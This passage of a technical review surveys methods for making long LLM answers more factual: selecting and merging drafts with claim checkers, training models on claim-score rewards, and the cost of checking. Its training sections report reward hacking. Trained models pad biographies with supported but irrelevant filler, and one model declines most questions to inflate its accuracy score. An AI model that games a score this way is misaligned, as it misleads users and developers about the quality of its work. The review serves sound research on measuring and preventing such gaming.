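They also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. This lowered quality by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, even after counting any benefit from choosing among more varied drafts. They did not test different searches or different models, which might produce more useful variety.

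More drafts can also make a wrong answer look more certain. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* that when extra samples stop producing new correct answers, they tend to repeat the same wrong one, and voting gains little.

If a claim fails in every draft, choosing among the drafts won't help, so the program should correct the claim or search again.

### Comparing drafts of different lengths

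Precision also tends to fall as answers get longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, precision was 94.5% for requests of 100 words, 92.2% for 200 and 90.5% for 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell only from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

They tested three possible explanations for the drop:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** The researchers put a wrong fact into the first sentence and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.
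- **A long text makes accuracy harder to maintain.** They had the model write a section of fixed length about the person's career, after a section on another topic. Making the earlier section longer, from about 100 to 400 words, changed the career section's precision only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the space between early life and career raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3%, and other pairs of topics gave similar gains.

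The evidence best supports the third explanation. A model asked for more words on the same topic adds details it is less sure about.

Choosing drafts by precision therefore favours short ones, even when most of the extra material in longer drafts is correct. If the 500-word biographies included all the claims in the 100-word ones and had the same number of claims per word, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words must have been correct. Choosing the short version would raise precision by four percentage points but lose most of the information.

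The simplest solution is to ask for the same length for every draft. Otherwise, a selector could compare each draft's precision with the average for its length. A 500-word biography with 92% precision would be 1.5 points above GPT-4o's average for that length, while a 100-word one with 93% would be 1.5 points below. The averages would need to come from the same model and a similar subject, since precision fell much less with length for descriptions than for biographies. Zhao and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

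Short drafts also have noisier scores. With the example checker and 80% of claims true, the random error in precision has a standard deviation of about 11 points for a draft with 10 claims and 5.5 points for one with 40. A short draft is more likely to get a very high score by luck, which gives it another advantage under a precision rule.

Counting supported claims has the opposite problem. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) tried choosing the longest of 50 ChatGPT answers to questions that ask for a list. Recall, the share of the reference list that the answer included, rose from 13.8% for an ordinary answer to 18.3%, but precision fell from 21.4% to 17.2%.

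### Early systems that chose answers with evidence

Researchers were selecting among sourced answers before claim checkers became common. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations for its answers. They also trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They used it to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each question, and people preferred the selected answers to ones written by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

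*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. A reward model again picked among several answers. People rated 80% of the answers as high quality on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set of Reddit questions asking for explanations. When the system declined the third of questions whose answers scored lowest, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. This is why Step 5 of the procedure has a minimum score.

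Both reward models scored an answer as a whole, so a convincing answer could win despite a false statement.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses feedback to improve one answer. It retrieves passages from scientific papers and drafts an answer with citations. The model then writes feedback on the draft, searches for more passages if the feedback calls for them, and revises. Finally, it checks the citations and adds missing ones to statements that need support.

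### Merging the good parts of several drafts

Choosing one draft means accepting its mistakes and losing the good parts of the others. Suppose each draft has an independent 50% chance of making each of five mistakes. With eight drafts, there is only a 22% chance that at least one avoids all five, but a 98% chance that each of the five points is right in at least one draft. A program that could recognise and combine the correct parts could therefore nearly always produce a draft with none of the five mistakes.

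Atomic Self-Consistency, the method that Thirukovalluru and colleagues introduced, merges drafts in four steps:

1. **Split.** A program divides 50 drafts into sentences, which the researchers used in place of smaller claims to save money.
2. **Cluster.** It groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps the longest sentence from each group.
3. **Filter.** It removes groups with too few sentences, on the assumption that a statement is more reliable if many drafts make it.
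4. **Summarise.** The model that wrote the drafts combines the remaining sentences into an answer and leaves out irrelevant ones.

For questions that ask for a list, the method groups list items instead of sentences and skips the summary.

The researchers also tested a version that replaced the filter with an evidence check. It retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each group and kept the group if at least one passage supported it. The table shows the results with ChatGPT. The first two columns of numbers measure how much of a reference answer the response covered.

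| Method | Ambiguous factual questions | Explanations | List precision | List recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draft | 37.1% | 18.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Draft that agrees most with the others | 39.1% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Merged, filtered by agreement | 44.1% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Merged, filtered by evidence | 45.0% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Merging covered more of the reference answers than choosing did. But for the ambiguous questions, the agreement filter explains only a small part of the gain, since merging the same number of randomly chosen groups reached 42.6%. Merged answers were also nearly twice as long as ordinary ones, and the coverage measure does not penalise false additions. Length alone wasn't enough, because the longest single draft scored only 37.8%.

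The filter mattered much more for lists, where random groups gave a precision of 11.9%. The evidence check did poorly there too, keeping an average of 41 items per list, while the agreement filter kept 7. One reason may be that a merged pool contains many different false items. If a pool has 10 correct items and 90 false ones, a checker that accepts 90% of the correct items and 30% of the false ones would keep 9 correct and 27 false. An evidence checker therefore needs to accept a smaller share of false items when the items come from 50 drafts than when they come from one.

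A merged answer also needs another check. The instructions for the summary step included "add any missing details", so the model could introduce statements that were not in any draft and had not been filtered. Two supported sentences can also conflict, for example if one gives Eastmere's original £4 charge and the other gives the later £6 charge.

*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines drafts while the model writes the final answer. The method samples several drafts and makes a prompt from each one, containing the question, the draft and the question again. The model then processes all the prompts in parallel. For each next word or piece of a word, it adds up the log probabilities from all the prompts and chooses the option with the highest total. It adds that choice to every prompt before the next step, so the result is a single text. A statement that appears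 in most drafts is likely to appear in the final answer, even if its wording differs between drafts.

In tests on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this method raised the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists by 1.1 to 15.4 percentage points. Llama 3 improved the most, from 26.6% to 42.0%, but more than half its statements were still wrong.

On LongFact's prompts, F1@128 rose by 1.6 to 8.5 points. Precision rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, while recall rose by 1.9 to 11.4, so most of the improvement came from including more correct facts. Three other methods that wrote a new answer from several drafts usually lowered recall, sometimes by more than 20 points.

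### When agreement misleads

Both merging methods rely mainly on agreement among drafts, which requires no search. Agreement helps when the correct facts recur across drafts and the errors vary, but it fails when the model keeps repeating the same error. If 35 of 50 drafts give 2017 as the year Eastmere's charge began and eight correctly give 2019, a filter that requires ten drafts to agree will keep the wrong date and remove the right one. If a search found the council notice, checking the drafts against it would keep 2019 and remove 2017.

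Agreement can also preserve outdated information. If the model learned about the £4 charge but not the later increase, nearly every draft may give the old price. A correct detail that appears in only a few drafts may be dropped, even though it would be easy to confirm.

These methods can work even on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, Cheng and colleagues' method raised the share of truthful answers by 3.7 to 10.0 points. Simply asking Llama 2 to choose the draft most consistent with the others lowered the share by 4.4 points. This drop may have little to do with agreement, because Cheng and colleagues and Thirukovalluru and colleagues both found that models asked to do this often pick the first draft in the list. A claim checker can avoid this problem by scoring each draft separately.

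Thirukovalluru and colleagues suggest relying on agreement for common statements and using a further check for rare ones. This would save money, but it would accept the 2017 date. It would be safer to search for every statement the answer depends on, however many drafts contain it.

### Evidence from current models

No published study appears to have directly tested best-of-N with retrieval-based claim scores on models from 2025 or 2026. In such a test, the checker would choose among long drafts, and people or an independent method would grade the chosen one. If the same checker did the grading, the winner's curse would make the method look better than it is.

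The closest evidence is from the 2024 comparison by Cheng and colleagues, which included a method that scores drafts claim by claim. It splits each draft into facts, checks each fact against the other drafts rather than retrieved sources, and returns the draft with the highest score. On LongFact, the method raised precision for all six models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, but lowered recall for all six, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. This is the trade-off between precision and completeness that the three-draft example would suggest. For biographies, the method's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.1.

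More recent studies cover mathematics and computer tasks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how a checker's mistakes worsen selection. A small model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the researchers randomly reversed some of a perfect checker's verdicts.

| How the answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
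| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| One answer without selection | 20.9% |

A checker that was wrong 30% of the time did worse than a vote without a checker. One that looked only at the answer's format solved 21.3%, so it was almost useless for choosing. A claim score averages many verdicts, so a single mistake should matter less. But a real checker's mistakes are not random and may favour drafts whose false claims sound plausible.

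Kwok and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a successful attempt at a computer task higher than a failed one. Accuracy was 73.1% with the coarsest scoring and 77.5% with the finest. Scoring three criteria separately and combining them gave 78.3%, slightly better than the 75.2% to 76.4% from any one criterion alone. Every comparison had a clear winner, whereas two drafts of a briefing may differ by only a few claims.

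Recent research agents also combine several attempts. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* runs several lines of reasoning and averages their predictions while writing the answer, much like Integrative Decoding. This raised accuracy by up to 10.2 points on XBench-DeepSearch and 4.8 points on GAIA. DeepVerifier, Wan and colleagues' feedback system, raised accuracy from 5% to 10% in its best round on BrowseComp, a set of very hard web-search questions. These benchmarks grade a short final answer, so the gains are weak evidence of accuracy in long reports.

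The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Heavy Mode" in which several agents investigate the same question in different ways, and each writes a condensed report with an answer. A final model combines the reports. Because the reports leave out redundant steps, the final model can read them all at once, but a claim checker working only from them would not have the original sources.

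## What happens when a model is trained to raise its claim score?

Best-of-N sampling only picks from drafts the model already writes, but training can make a rare kind of high-scoring draft common. Suppose one biography in 1,000 scores well because it is padded with true but irrelevant facts. A set of eight drafts would include such a biography only 0.8% of the time. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely after each round of attempts, so padding could become the model's usual style.

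Researchers measure how far a model has moved from its starting point with a number called the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the divergence for choosing the best of n drafts as

log n − (n − 1) / n.

The divergence is 1.2 for the best of eight drafts and only 5.9 for the best of a thousand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that if answer quality follows a bell curve, a model at divergence K can improve by at most √(2K) standard deviations. That limit is about 1.6 for the best of eight drafts and 6.3 for a training run that reaches a divergence of 20. The same limit applies to a flawed score, so training can also raise that score much further than picking the best draft can.

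Eventually the score may rise without quality improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this using a large model in place of human judges. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, quality first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell. As divergence increased, this happened more slowly with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. Training carries extra risk because it can move the model further from the original.

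In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer met a list of criteria. They then checked the criteria that the judge had newly started to mark as met. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. Testing the judge only on the original model's answers would have underestimated its error rate.

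### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before writing long factual answers. During training, a faster version of VeriScore counted each answer's claims (T) and supported claims (S). The reward was

S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × w,

where w is 1 if a judge preferred the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format got −1.

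Each term discourages a different cheat. The first is close to factual precision and discourages false claims. A model can get high precision by stating one safe fact, so the second term gives credit for detail, with less for each additional claim. A model could still score well on both terms by listing correct facts about something else. In an early experiment, a model was asked to identify Leon Wildes. It described him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term discourages this by giving credit for relevance and general quality.

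The researchers tested several combinations on six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
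| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main published result is for the version rewarded for precision and relevance. Its precision rose by 23.1 points and its supported claims by 23%, and GPT-4o judged its answers slightly better. The version rewarded for precision and detail but not relevance had the highest precision, so anyone looking only at precision would have chosen it, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

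The main version gives the detail term no weight. Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims, perhaps because the "+ 1" already favours longer answers. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 gets 0.67 from the first term, while one with 40 out of 50 gets 0.78.

A model can still raise this reward by padding its answer. Suppose a briefing on Eastmere has 5 supported claims out of 10, so the first term is 5/11, or 0.45. Adding 20 true claims about road charges in general raises that term to 25/31, or 0.81. With μ at 0.1, losing the comparison with the reference answer would lower the reward by only 0.1.

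Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no humans checked the answers. They also warn that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks, although they used different underlying models for training and evaluation.

### An all-or-nothing reward

In a separate project, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, which gives no partial credit. A judge compares the whole answer with retrieved passages, without splitting it into claims. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, so a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict can pass.

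If an answer has n claims, each with an independent probability q of passing, its expected reward is q^n. For 20 claims that are each 95% likely to pass, this is 0.36. Adding a claim can never raise the expected reward, even if the claim is certainly true, so the model has no incentive to pad. But the safest answer is one that says almost nothing. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

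The next table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference system.

| Reward used in training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

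In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model removed mostly errors. The model also learned to decline questions, including 55% of those in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

The VeriScore reward reduced errors almost as much in long answers, but the AlpacaEval score dropped by 12.5 points. The trained model tended to write broad statements with little detail. This comparison seems to have used VeriScore without a relevance term, so it is weak evidence about the full three-part reward. The result matches the other group's finding that rewarding precision alone raises claim scores but makes answers less attractive to a judge.

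### Rebuilding five methods

Both projects reported their own results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) carried out the first independent reproduction of five training methods, including the three-part reward (which they call FactGRPO) but not the all-or-nothing reward. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup, as far as the available code and data allowed.

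| Method | What training favours | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision | Biography precision 5.6 points above standard training | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with claim scores above a threshold | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with credit for declining | SimpleQA score up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7%, using the released model |
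| FactGRPO | The three-part reward | Biography precision up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Precision up 1.2 points without its search step | Up 0.3 points |

None of the original results reproduced in full. FLAME's gain in precision partly held up, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with answers from standard training, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The rebuilt version used different reward models and a newer judge, which may explain some of the gap.

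FactAlign's result depended on the other examples in its training data. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) judged whole answers by F1@100, which is harder to exploit than precision, and accepted a sentence only if all its claims had support. They also mixed in general examples of answers people prefer. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Gemma model without those general examples, its score fell. Huang and Chen had also found a slight fall without them. When Amatya and colleagues tested a larger model that Huang and Chen had released, it beat its starting model by 2.7 points.

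KnowRL's result shows how a score can rise while a model becomes less useful. The score is the percentage of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, excluding any the model declines. On 500 questions, the released model declined 93%, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The score rose only because the model attempted so few questions. The training reward is 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the chance of being correct is p, the average reward for attempting an answer is 3p − 1, so declining gives a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds.

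FactGRPO's rebuilt result was also far below the published one, but this was one of the least equal comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues updated the whole model over about 3,700 steps. The rebuilt version ran for 400 steps and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Its average reward barely changed during training. Amatya and colleagues accept that their run used a tenth of the original training and did not test the method at full strength.

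### One test for all five

The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the five methods and scored the resulting models with the same version of VeriScore. The table shows the results for about 490 biographies. The last two columns count only claims that a model classified as relevant to the request.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
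|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method substantially improved the results. FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's F1@20 for relevant claims was 0.017 higher than the original model's, a small but statistically significant gain that would not have been significant with K at 23 instead of 20. Results were similar on 248 general factual instructions. On short questions, no method improved significantly, and FactGRPO and FAITH lost 18 and 25 points of accuracy, respectively, on TruthfulQA.

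Most of the methods first train a model on example answers and then on the claim score or another reward. Amatya and colleagues tested the first stage separately and found that the second changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. Because the second stage had so little effect, these runs are weak evidence about what happens when a model is trained much harder to raise its claim score.

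That makes it easier to reconcile the reproduction with the original papers. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a model with VeriScore as the reward, using their own code, and saw a large drop in errors. Longer training can probably raise claim scores a good deal, but it is much less certain that the answers improve, since relevance or general quality fell in several of the original experiments. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on one fairly small model, so larger models or longer runs could give different results.

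### Filler claims

Filler claims, which are supported but irrelevant, appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The first term of the reward gave this answer 0.93. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model mostly described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead, and its answer got 0.67. VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims, such as two that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader.

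The two biographies come from a first run that accidentally left out the relevance term. A second run with that term behaved much the same, and its reward still rose with the number of filler claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers want.

But the 36% doesn't show that training caused the padding. Among the methods that wrote long biographies, between 36% and 46% of answers had filler claims, so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its biography precision by 4 points, compared with 7 for the original model. On the general instructions, FactGRPO had the larger drop, 15 points compared with 13. The reward clearly gives credit for filler, but there is only weak evidence that this short training run produced more of it.

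For all the models that answered at length, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Padding therefore matters even when nobody has trained a model on the score, including when a program uses precision to choose between drafts.

### How much the checker changes the result

The choice of evidence had a larger effect than any training method. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the original model. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the original model to above it.

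Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels matched, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all the original model's biography claims, about 57% would have support, compared with the 35% VeriScore measured. This is only a rough illustration, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates exclude claims the two researchers labelled differently.

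The relevance filter made a similar mistake. The annotators agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The drop of 4 to 15 points is therefore probably too large. Training against this filter could also teach a model to leave out useful details that the filter wrongly rejects.

### Making the score harder to exploit

A score can at least ignore repeated and obvious claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that models trained to write such claims could reach over 80% precision without giving any substantial information. Their method, CORE, selects which of the splitter's claims to count before the judge checks them.

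CORE first compares the claims with one another. If one claim follows from another, it keeps at most one of them, so "Michael Collins was a pilot" doesn't add to the score if "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" is already counted. It also compares the claims with the original text, so that it keeps fewer claims that the splitter made up.

CORE chooses which claims to keep by giving each one a weight based on how surprising it is. The user supplies statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A model then estimates the probability p of the claim given each statement, and the weight is the lowest value of −log p. A claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of 0.01, and one with 1% gets 4.6. CORE selects the compatible set with the highest total weight, and a further rule excludes claims that follow directly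 from the user's statements. The judge checks only the claims that remain.

CORE also prevents a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If an answer claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, its ordinary precision is 50%. CORE can keep the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, which is false, so the score is zero.

CORE would probably not remove the facts about garden designers, because they are neither repetitive nor obvious from the fact that Diego Suarez exists. Jiang and colleagues allow for an additional relevance check, which could remove them, but it would also remove many useful claims unless it were more accurate than the one in the reproduction.

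A more accurate judge also helps only with what the score measures. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the three reference models rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. Using the list of criteria, those reference models rated the finished model's answers higher than the original model's on 86% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the list, they rated the original's answers higher on 78%.

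On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The criteria help explain why, since about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to checking for errors or other things it should avoid.

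## What does checking cost, and when does more of it stop helping?

Checking a long answer usually takes many more model calls than writing it. *VeriFastScore* counts the calls VeriScore makes to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore makes one model call per sentence to extract the claims, then one search and one model call per claim. These 60 calls, including the searches, take about 100 seconds if they run one after another. The searches cost less than two cents, and the model calls take about 80% of the time.

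SAFE makes far more calls. *EAVer* counts up to 13 for each relevant claim: two to rewrite and filter it, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict. With the 14 extraction calls, the same answer could need 313 calls in total.

Checking several drafts to choose among them multiplies the work. Eight drafts of this size would take VeriScore 480 calls, including 184 searches, and over 13 minutes. Reusing verdicts on shared claims would reduce the number of searches. If 15 of each draft's 23 claims appear in every draft and the other eight appear only in that draft, there are 15 + 8 × 8 = 79 different claims, so the program needs 79 searches instead of 184.

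### What parallel calls save

Most of these calls don't depend on each other, so a program can run them at the same time. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed two checkers on the same 50 answers, first with one call at a time and then with up to 100 at once. Both checkers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on two H100 processors.

| Checker | Calls | Seconds per answer | Searches | Input tokens | Output tokens |
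|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One at a time | 198.1 | 51.7 | 55,666 | 5,702 |
| FActScore | Parallel | 10.6 | 52.0 | 56,678 | 5,926 |
| VeriScore | One at a time | 234.5 | 32.6 | 335,910 | 3,443 |
| VeriScore | Parallel | 10.9 | 32.6 | 334,078 | 3,407 |

VeriScore became about 21 times faster, but the number of searches and tokens it used hardly changed. At these rates, checking eight drafts would take about a minute and a half and use 260 searches and 2.7 million input tokens. A company that pays by the search and the token would get its results sooner but pay about the same.

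Some steps also have to wait for others. The checker must extract a claim before it can search for it, and SAFE uses the results of each search to write the next query, so its five searches for a claim can't run at the same time.

Token counts are hard to compare between papers. In the FaStfact tests, Wan and colleagues reported that VeriScore used about 22,800 tokens per answer, roughly a fifteenth of the figure above. The answers differed, but that probably can't explain such a large gap, so the two counts may include different parts of the prompts.

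Checking time matters most in training, where a model writes thousands of answers and each one needs a score. When Li and colleagues used FActScore as the reward, a training step took 1,141 seconds, of which checking took 1,056. In their own method, they do the searching before training. They sample eight answers to each training question, check the claims against Wikipedia and turn the supported ones into a checklist. During training, one model compares each new answer with the checklist and another judges the answer's claims without retrieving sources.

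This cut a 100-step run from 31.7 hours to 5.9, or 212 seconds per step, after about 20 hours of preparation on four processors. But the model that judges from memory matched only 83% of the labels in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. A checklist also requires knowing the questions in advance, so it wouldn't help with a new request from Calder Bay's council.

### Extracting and judging in one pass

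VeriFastScore cuts the total number of searches and model calls from 60 to 15. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, which takes 14 searches instead of 23. It then puts the whole answer and all the search previews, about 4,000 tokens, into one prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on VeriScore's output, lists every claim with its verdict in a single call.

| Time per answer | Searching | Model calls | Total |
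|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s |

*VeriFastScore* reports an overall speedup of 6.6 times, but these averages give about 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups on individual answers. Searching now takes more than half the time, so a faster model would help less than before.

The faster system's scores had a correlation with VeriScore's of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of a set of models. But it gave the same verdict on only 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave the opposite verdict on 17.6%, and left out 15%. The faster system may be good enough for ranking models, but it is risky for deciding which sentences to delete.

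The paper's first author also checked 401 claims from 21 answers by hand. The system had misjudged 8.5% of them against the evidence, and in about three quarters of those mistakes it had marked a claim as supported when it wasn't. It had also missed claims in 29% of the answers. In half of those answers, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so a false statement in the opening paragraph could have been left out of the score.

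This only worked with training. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same task with three worked examples, it missed 71% of VeriScore's claims. They also tried to save more time by training a model to produce the score directly, without listing any claims. Its accuracy was 75% on the training examples but only 45% on new ones, and they dropped the approach.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

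A judge probably doesn't need a search to confirm that Paris is in France. FaStfact therefore has the model give a first verdict on each claim as it extracts it. The verdict can be definite ("supported", "non-supported" or "irrelevant") or less certain (such as "likely supported" or "unsure"). FaStfact skips the search only if the verdict is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

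If an answer has N sentences and M claims, and FaStfact reads w sentences at a time and searches for a share p of the claims, it needs

N / w + p × M model calls and p × M searches,

assuming one query per claim. VeriScore needs N + M model calls and M searches. If FaStfact read the 14-sentence answer in one piece and skipped two thirds of the searches, as it did for GPT-4o's answers, it would need about 9 model calls and 8 searches, compared with VeriScore's 37 and 23. The saving is smaller than it looks, because FaStfact also has to download whole pages.

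In Wan and colleagues' test, FaStfact used 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. FacTool, an older checker, used only 4,480, but its scores were the furthest from the human-derived ones. FaStfact's claim count came closest to the annotators' when it processed at least 28 sentences at once, which also took fewer tokens than processing smaller groups.

FIRE, a system from 2025, starts from the same idea but varies the number of searches, searching again whenever it can't reach a verdict on a claim from the evidence it has found. This doesn't guarantee fewer searches. In the tests reported in *EAVer*, FIRE averaged 37.7 searches per answer, while VeriScore averaged 19.2 because it searches at most once per claim.

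### Grouping related claims

Searches can also overlap. Separate searches for when Eastmere's charge began, what drivers pay and how far traffic fell may all return the same council report. EAVer avoids this by grouping claims about the same subject. One trained model runs the whole check:

1. List the claims, giving each one a subject and a confidence level of high, medium or low.
2. Group the claims that share a subject.
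3. If every claim in a group has high confidence, judge the group from memory.
4. Otherwise, search once for the group, write a one-line note of the useful evidence and judge every claim in it.

The notes stay in the model's context, so it can use them for later claims too. The model learned the procedure from 1,447 examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which had been given the correct labels and told to reach them through evidence.

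The next table compares EAVer with other checkers and with models that judge claims from memory. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The false-support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a system marks as supported. The first test uses labels from VeriScore, and the second uses the human-corrected labels from the FaStfact study.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriScore labels | False support | Macro-F1, human labels | False support |
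|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8% | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 73.4% | 41.6% | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 42.1% |
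| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.3% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 49.5% | 89.2% | 54.3% | 89.7% |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1 on both tests while using about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. But it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

The first test is a weak measure of accuracy. When VeriScore was rerun with GPT-4.1 and new searches, it reached a macro-F1 of only 63.4% against its own earlier labels. EAVer and VeriFastScore also had an advantage because both were trained on labels from the same source. FIRE's results are almost identical to SAFE's on this test but clearly different on the second, so the near match may be an error.

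The comparison with human labels is more informative, but it leaves out FaStfact. It counts only verdicts on claims worded similarly to a labelled claim, so each system is graded on a somewhat different set of claims. EAVer's prompt also includes the approximate number of claims in the answer, a hint that a user wouldn't normally have.

Removing one part of EAVer at a time in the test with human labels gives a better idea of what each part contributes. The full system averaged 4.1 searches in that test.

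| Version | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10 | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| No grouping | 6.35 | 71.8% | 39.4% |
| No skipping of searches | 7.65 | 72.2% | 36.1% |
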